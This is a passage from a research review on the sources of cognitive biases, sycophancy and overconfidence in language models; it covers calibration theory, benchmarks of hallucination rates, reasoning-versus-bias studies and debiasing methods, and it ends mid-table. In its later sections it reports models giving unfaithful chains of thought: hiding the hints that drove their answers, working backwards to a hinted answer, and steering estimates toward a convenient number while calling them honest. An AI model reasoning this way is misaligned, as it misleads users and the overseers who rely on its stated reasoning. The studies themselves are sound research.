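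The low number of flips that Gupta and colleagues found in base models is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues tested several of the same models with a very similar suggestion, and their base models flipped more often than the tuned ones. Gupta and colleagues' prompts were written for chatbots and may have confused the base models. A base model that always chose the same letter would sometimes be right by luck and would never flip. However, Yao and colleagues got broadly similar results with and without a chat format, so the format alone probably isn't the reason.

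The effect of preference tuning on Olmo 3 7B is also unsettled. It raised capitulation by 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test but only 3.3 in Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, which already changed about 60% of the instruction-tuned model's correct answers, so a milder objection might show the effect of later training more clearly. Both studies, and a third by Yao and colleagues, found that preference tuning reduced capitulation in Tülu 3. Preference tuning therefore has no fixed effect, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem that agreement rises or falls depending on the rewards.

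None of these studies can rule out an indirect influence from earlier preference tuning. Much of the instruction data came from chatbots that had already been preference-tuned, so sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning could have started in the preference tuning of another model. In a check that Yang and colleagues describe as preliminary, one dataset of human preferences activated their sycophancy direction less than either kind of tuning data did. A cleaner test would be to take a base model trained only on text from before chatbots and tune it on answers written by people.

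## Overconfidence and guessing

Different training stages seem to contribute to overconfidence in different ways. Pretraining makes some factual errors hard to avoid, but it tends to produce a model whose confidence matches its accuracy fairly well. Later training can weaken that match and teach the model to guess when it should express uncertainty. Overconfidence is a systematic error and the same explanations apply to it, though it isn't strictly a reasoning bias as defined here, because no irrelevant feature of the prompt causes it.

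### Stated confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions at each of three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Calibrated model: correct | Overconfident model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The second model's confidence is too high by 10, 15 and 20 points. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 15 points. Good calibration does not require knowledge. For example, a model that answers true-or-false questions at random, with 50% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated.

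On multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at about the same confidence.

### Why prediction produces calibration

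The pretraining loss penalises poor calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the loss becomes

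−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

The model has learned no new facts, but its predictions have improved. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a more general version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement the model considers likely by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the total probability the model gives to those statements minus their actual frequency, which is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 in the example above. Training pushes the slope towards zero, where the two figures match. This reasoning applies to text like the training text, so a model could still be badly calibrated on unusual questions.

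The best-known comparison of calibration before and after tuning comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

### Calibration about meanings

A letter is a single token, but most answers are longer. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" express the same answer, so the probability of one token doesn't measure the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled many replies to each question and used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. If 70 of 100 replies mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

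In one study, base and tuned models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters answered four sets of questions in a single word, in a sentence or with a chain of thought. Only base models that answered without a chain of thought were reliably calibrated.

It is surprising that base models are calibrated on whole answers, because pretraining scores only individual tokens. To become less confident in the answer "Paris", a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to give that answer before it generates any words. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is feasible for short factual answers. A model that reasons first can't easily predict which answer it will reach, which would explain why a chain of thought harms calibration even in base models. They proved parts of this argument, but it also assumes that pretraining finds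 every improvement that is easy to learn.

Tuning can also damage a model's calibration. Instruction tuning, which normally keeps the next-token loss, did much less damage on its own than DPO, which rewards preferred answers instead of matching frequencies. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. The tuned-model formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer of two a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. If the reward favours that answer strongly enough to multiply its odds by e², about 7.4, the probability rises to 95%. The model is still right only 70% of the time, because it favours the same answers as before.

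Calibration errors after tuning can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 25.2% on medical questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning and DPO. Using a base model to correct the tuned model's confidence reduced the error to 5.4%. The same method, using Gemma 3 12B, reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Gemma comes from Google, not OpenAI, so the second result doesn't show that GPT-4o's own base model was well calibrated.

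### Errors that calibration can't prevent

Even a well-calibrated model will produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model can learn the date only if the training text mentions it.

Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. Statisticians estimate how much remains unseen from the share of things seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five later sightings should be of a new species. By the same logic, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and a guess at one of them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A base model should therefore get roughly 20% or more of birthday facts wrong.

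The exact theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.18 − δ. With one million, it falls to about 0.08 − δ, so the theorem's lower bound is strongest for large collections of facts.

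A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors. But people state birthdays in the training text, so this model would predict that text poorly and δ would be large. A model that predicts the text well will therefore be calibrated but still make errors.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, so these errors can't come from imitating mistakes in the text. It also doesn't assume that the model is a transformer or that it predicts one token at a time. As with the sensitivity to probable answers, the pressure towards these errors comes from modelling text in general. Real training text does contain mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to copy some of them as well.

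A model can guess wrong without being overconfident. A calibrated model might give each day of the year a probability of about 0.3%, then produce one because the question asks for a date. The reader sees the answer but not its low probability. Tuning could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, so the remaining question is why tuned models still guess.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose that a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

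| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.80 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing gives a better expected score than not answering, however unlikely the guess is to be right. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is greater than t. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points.

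Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise their models for such tests produce models that guess. The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it changes a model's behaviour.

Reasoning training can create the same incentive directly, because it often rewards only a correct final answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested this by training small Qwen and Gemma models with different rewards. Qwen2.5 3B was overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, but well calibrated when the reward also used the Brier score.

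The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average score is 0.40 when it claims 100% confidence and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it claims 60%. A lower score means a higher reward, so the model gets the most reward when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Results for the other models and datasets were similar, apart from one case that the study attributes to badly formatted answers. This is good evidence that the choice of reward affects overconfidence, although the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

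### Reward models and signs of confidence

Preference tuning may also encourage overconfidence by rewarding answers that express more confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to the end of answers and had reward models rate the results. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the test data labelled the answer as better or worse.

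The researchers then added a high confidence score to the end of the worse answer in each pair and a low one to the end of the better answer. The reward models chose the worse answer considerably more often. A language model trained with such rewards could learn to report high confidence regardless of its accuracy. But the experiment tested confidence scores rather than confident wording, so it doesn't show whether answers that say "definitely" get higher rewards than answers that say "probably".

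### How often the leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its test page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

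The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 vary widely. The table combines that page with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Reasoning effort | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
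| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the test, is also near the top of this range. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. This implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it did not answer correctly.

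These models were all pretrained to predict the next token, so that objective alone can't explain why their rates range from 4% to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also depends on how much reasoning the user requests, so training isn't the only influence.

Changes between releases also suggest that guessing is partly separate from knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Yet Artificial Analysis recorded almost the same accuracy for both, at 55% and 56%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Changes in post-training are a likely explanation, but the releases may also differ in pretraining.

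A low rate doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because a model that declines too many questions will also have one. The test doesn't measure how confident the models are, but it does show how much the scoring rule affects the comparison. On an earlier version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon answered 50%. With a penalty for wrong answers, their net scores were 43 and 42.

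Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall ranking, and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guessed, its accuracy would be 72% and its hallucination rate 100%, so it would earn 7.2 points for accuracy and none for avoiding wrong guesses. If it declined to answer the others, it would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong guesses, a total of 11.

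## Whether reasoning before answering reduces bias

Many of the experiments described so far made models answer at once. A model that shows a bias under those conditions might correct it if it reasoned first. There are three ways to get more reasoning out of a model, and they test different things:

- A user can ask the model to think step by step, which leaves its weights unchanged.
- A developer can put the model through reasoning training, which changes the weights.
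- A user can let a reasoning model think for longer by raising the limit on its thinking tokens.

### The prediction from psychology

Dual-process theory attributes biases such as anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, deliberate thinking. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, describe supporting evidence that people who judge syllogisms under a time limit rely more on whether the conclusion is believable and less on whether it follows from the premises. If a chain of thought works like human deliberation, a model's biases should shrink as it reasons more.

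If reasoning before answering reduces a bias, the bias lies in the model's quick answer, and the model can correct it. If it doesn't, the bias may also affect the reasoning, since the same network writes it, or the final answer may not depend on the reasoning. Neither result shows which training stage the bias came from, because working through a problem could correct a bias copied from human text just as well as one added by preference tuning.

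### Seven models and 30 scenarios

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Kraishan, tests the prediction directly. It uses 30 scenarios from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered the control and treatment versions of each scenario ten times at each setting, giving 12,350 responses in total.

Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, but the models' actual use of tokens varied much less:

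| Reasoning model | Compared with | Average thinking tokens at the three limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 437 to 620 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking on | GPT-5.1, thinking off | 116 to 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,555 to 1,617 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct | 1,321 to 1,440 |

Here the bias score is the average shift divided by the length of the answer scale rather than by the larger answer, so a move from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale scores 2/10 = 0.20.

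The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was slightly larger with reasoning in all four families. For GPT-5.1, it was 0.299 with thinking and 0.243 without. Across the four families, the average difference was +0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Reasoning may therefore have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have reduced the average shift by much more than 0.01.

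Thinking for longer didn't reliably reduce the shift in any model either. Claude is the best test, because its thinking ranged from nothing to about 800 tokens, and its shifts stayed about the same size. The other models had narrow ranges. GPT-5.1 effectively thought either briefly or not at all, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons also involve separately trained models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

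The results differed in direction across the six biases. Escalation of commitment means sticking with a failing plan because one has already invested in it, and availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

| Bias | Average score | Models leaning in the human direction | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 7 of 7 | 0.037 |
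| Framing | −0.336 | 0 of 7 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 0 of 7 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | 0 of 7 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | 0 of 7 | 0.197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 1 of 7 | 0.256 |

Each test uses just five scenarios, so only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable. Loss aversion has the largest average but also the widest uncertainty, because results varied greatly across its five scenarios.

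### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and five of the seven models. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Kraishan contrasts this with the extra thinking, which didn't reduce anchoring, and suggests that directing a model's attention may work better than giving it more time. The contrast is tentative, because neither change had a statistically significant effect on anchoring.

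### Problems with something to calculate

Reasoning has clearer benefits when a problem has a checkable answer. McCoy and colleagues found such benefits in their tests of o1, although the probability of the answer still affected the model's accuracy. But written reasoning is not always necessary. Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT avoided most intuitive errors even in very short answers.

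Knipper and colleagues report that reasoning models are better at resisting framing than other models of similar size. Their resistance score is the proportion of answers that do not show the human bias, so higher is better. The table compares two reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family:

| Model | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
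| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces only framing bias, but the reasoning model QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 on all eight biases. The Llama reasoning model did almost no better overall than its non-reasoning counterpart, so the effect probably depends on how the developer trained the reasoning model.

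These results conflict less with Kraishan's than they seem to. Knipper and colleagues count only answers that lean in the human direction, so a model with a reversed framing effect would get a high score. Their example of a framing question, a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, also has a right answer. A model that converts the first figure to an 89% success rate can identify the better surgeon. Kraishan instead compares answers to two versions of a judgment question, and a model given only one version has nothing to check its answer against.

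### When thinking makes answers worse

Deliberation does not always help people, and the same seems true of models. Prystawski and Goodman cite a 2024 study which found that using a chain of thought made models worse at tasks where deliberation also makes people worse.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but less accurate on LogiQA2, which mainly rewards pattern recognition, according to the study. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intended. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and the scope of a phrase, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after thinking further.

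Longer reasoning can also reinforce a mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b first expressed doubt about a factual question, then expressed more confidence as it reasoned, even though it lacked the information needed to answer. The study found signs of confirmation bias, in which the model recalled or invented details that supported its first guess.

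According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. The fall could be partly because models write more when a question is hard. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and found little evidence that thinking reduced accuracy.

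### Reasoning models as judges

Studies of models that compare two answers provide the best evidence that reasoning can reduce a bias. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 4B with thinking on and off. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, did the same with GPT-5.6. The table shows how consistent their verdicts were when an irrelevant feature changed:

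| Judge | Irrelevant feature | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Extra length in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Order of the answers | 90.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy also rose, with GPT-5.6 picking the better answer in 84.4% of cases without thinking and 93.1% with it. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on the order of the answers when it has little other basis for choosing. If so, reasoning may reduce the bias by giving the judge a better basis.

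Comparisons between different models are less clear. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a biasing feature turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and concluded that reasoning helps. But across the 12 biases they tested, the rate was 12.4% for Kimi-K2, which does not reason first, and 11.8% and 12.3% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The models differed mainly in the effect of order, which was 25.4% for Kimi-K2 and less than 10% for the other two.

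Reasoning gives less protection against social pressure when the judgment is partly a matter of taste. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of human preferences fell from 73% to 37%. The researchers conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than others on such material. Their figures are slightly more favourable to reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy on all four sets of preferences than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. However, GPT-4o, which also does not reason first, lost the least.

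Wang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning training could create a new bias. Reasoning models often favoured the second answer, perhaps because their training examples put the conclusion after the reasoning. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek models favoured the later one more strongly. But this bias is not specific to reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, responded similarly, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, the phrase overturned 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts, 8.7% of Kimi-K2's and 33.7% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, another non-reasoning model.

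### Reasons that leave out the cause

A chain of thought can look sound even when it omits what determined the answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. They test for it by adding a cue, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models biased towards a wrong answer wrote detailed justifications for it. The paper also describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

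Reasoning training reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The rate varies greatly with the kind of hint. On 445 logic puzzles described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

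The visible answer can also differ from the hidden thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The thinking and the visible answer differed in 55.4% of these cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Newer models often ignore such hints, which makes these tests less informative. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different cue in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side about half the time. Estimates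 from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did 58% of the time.

In one example, a good cause would receive money if the model's estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote that they were aiming for an estimate that would favor the good cause.

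Here the reasoning itself is biased, because each revision looks defensible but the model stops revising once it reaches a convenient number. Claude models were still less biased at higher reasoning settings. Longer reasoning was also associated with less bias in most models, but Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that it caused the reduction. A model may stop sooner when its first estimate is already on the convenient side.

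### Why some biases ran backwards

The reversed biases in Kraishan's study have two main explanations. One is that tuning has taught models to give textbook rational answers, and that they overcorrect. Kraishan favours this explanation but presents it as a hypothesis. The other is that the reversals come from the test scenarios.

The loss aversion result may fit the second explanation. Kraishan notes that someone who always chose the option worth more on average would also get a negative score on these scenarios. If so, the two versions differ in a way that should affect the choice, and the negative score may reflect correct calculation instead of bias.

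Framing is better evidence of overcorrection, because the correct score is zero, so −0.336 is an error. A model might make this error by recognising a favourable description and discounting it too much. When Claude and GPT-5.1 reasoned more, their scores across all six biases also moved slightly further from the human direction, which is consistent with some of the overcorrection happening during reasoning.

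Kraishan argues that chance in the choice of scenarios would not make all seven models lean the same way. But every model answered the same 30 scenarios, so one odd scenario could affect all seven. Itzhak and colleagues' data-swapping experiment provides better evidence against an effect of the scenarios. Their OLMo and T5 models had positive framing scores on the larger collection from which Kraishan drew the five framing scenarios. Either newer models respond to framing differently, or those five scenarios are unusual.

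Running the same five scenarios on the older models would show which is true. Testing for overcorrection would also require scores for a base model and for each later stage of its tuning, but all seven of Kraishan's models had already been tuned.

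## Removing biases and what a cure shows about the cause

If cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, as Itzhak and colleagues conclude, it may seem that developers should remove them there. More generally, one could argue that developers should remove a bias at the stage that produced it. This argument has three premises:

1. Researchers can identify the stage.
2. Later stages cannot undo the bias durably.
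3. An early fix survives the training that follows it.

None of these holds for every bias.

### Whether one stage is responsible

The evidence on why models follow misleading cues changed within months. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues attributed cue-following largely to tuning, because four of five base models almost never changed a correct answer. In October, three of the same researchers reached a more complicated conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Four of the six base models in the new study rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to change. In plain text, most base models did follow cues. When the base and tuned versions were both given plain text, the tuned version followed cues significantly less in four of the six pairs.

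The October study also traced cue-following to a few attention heads, parallel parts of an attention layer with their own weights. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue restored 69–92% of the correct answers that cues had changed, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into the tuned models barely changed their behaviour, which suggests that pretraining had already formed the heads.

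Tuning affected when and how strongly the heads acted. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

In these multiple-choice tests, pretraining supplied the mechanism for the bias, instruction tuning activated it in chats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Deleting sycophantic examples from the instruction data would not have prevented the bias, because none of the 200 examples were sycophantic.

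### Changing the pretraining text

A developer could delete biased passages from the pretraining text or add documents that show sound reasoning. But if models acquire belief bias because most statements in text are believable, deleting every fallacy would not remove the cause.

Such changes are also slow to test, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explains, because developers have to repeat all the post-training before they can measure the effect. A common shortcut is to train the finished model on the new documents. This can reduce its abilities, and the paper found that it also makes the model treat unrelated invented things as real. The paper proposes "grafting" instead:

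grafted model = finished model + (base model trained on the new documents − base model)

The subtraction isolates the change in the weights. Grafting installed false facts in models with up to 284 billion parameters and changed their values. But it adds the change after post-training, so it can't show whether a real change to the pretraining text would survive post-training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) directly tested whether the effects of pretraining text last through later training. It took four models whose pretraining text portrayed AI differently and gave them all the same instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Models trained on positive portrayals still behaved better than the baselines. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites mixed results for documents added between pretraining and post-training.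 Their effects lasted through reinforcement learning in one study but tended to disappear during reasoning training in another.

All of this evidence concerns values and general behaviour, and added text may have less effect on reasoning biases such as framing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has a design suited to testing this. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, added its special documents at different points in pretraining, and gave every model the same post-training.

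### Attention that ignores the order of documents

Position bias has a remedy that acts on the architecture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed how an already trained model processes a set of documents:

1. Every document can attend to all the others, including later ones. Within a document, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens.
2. For each document, the method calculates how relevant the others are, using attention without position encodings.
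3. It then assigns new positions, with the document itself last and the most relevant others closest to it.

None of these steps uses the original order, and the researchers prove that the output is the same for every order. This standard is stricter than Li and colleagues' standard, which requires only similar average accuracy in every order. A model could meet their standard while getting different questions right in each order.

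The table shows how often three models picked the better of two answers to reasoning problems:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Shuffled | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that their method scores about 8 points higher than the shuffled order for these models. But a shuffled order should score roughly midway between the two fixed orders, and all three shuffled scores are lower than that. Compared with the midpoint, the gains are only about 0, 4 and 5 points.

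The method took about twice as long as normal to judge two answers, and eight times as long to answer questions from 20 documents. On the second task, its accuracy was 2 points lower than with a shuffled order. The method has no effect on other biases, such as anchoring. *Set-LLM* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for its own attention mask and position encoding.

### Changing the instruction data

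Developers can also add instruction examples that demonstrate unbiased answers. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) does this for social stereotypes, which differ from reasoning biases but are a useful comparison. Its 500 examples show a stereotyped statement followed by steps such as recognising the stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it.

Training on these examples alone brought modest and inconsistent improvements. Having a model revise its own answer using the same steps helped more, with or without the training. The best results were an average bias of 2% and 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Bias also fell by up to 14.8 points for kinds of stereotype left out of the training.

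Training on instruction data can make a model worse if another model wrote the answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist users' wrong suggestions. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions in 81.4% of cases, down from 86.0%.

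### Giving doubtful votes less weight

If biased raters cause a bias, developers can reduce the influence of their biased votes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a rationality parameter to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Here β measures how reliably the rater chooses the answer with the higher reward, not the strength of tuning as in earlier formulas. When β is zero, the vote is a coin toss and carries no information about the rewards. Developers normally use one value for all votes, but Horter and colleagues calculate it for each vote:

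β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the vote. The developer chooses the threshold θ and the steepness k. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a vote with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.018, and a vote with D = 0.1 gets 0.982. At the start of training, when all answers have the same reward, a vote's effect on the rewards is proportional to β. Three votes with D = 0.9 together then have about one eighteenth of the effect of one vote with D = 0.1.

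The researchers tested this with questions from Malberg and colleagues' collection and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B chose the least biased answer 42.4% of the time before tuning. Tuning on the raters' preferences lowered this to 1.8% with a fixed β but raised it to 67.6% with the variable β. Part of the rise could come from learning the task, because the untuned model was a base model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed.

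Tuning on a smaller collection of eight biases also raised the share of unbiased answers to Malberg and colleagues' anchoring questions from 37.7% to 44.3%. Anchoring was one of the eight, so the improvement was on new questions about a bias already covered in tuning.

The method depends on a language model that can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most 1 point. Like the penalty for agreement described earlier, the method needs testing on real votes.

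### Consistency training

Sycophancy can be seen as a failure of invariance, as *Position* (2026) puts it. If x is a question and g(x) is the same question with an irrelevant cue, a model f should satisfy f(g(x)) = f(x). Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains no cue.
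2. The researchers add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning and answer to the question with the cue.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. The researchers trained the model on only one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on new questions with that cue and eight other biases. For most biases, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model trained on its own answers without cues.

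| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
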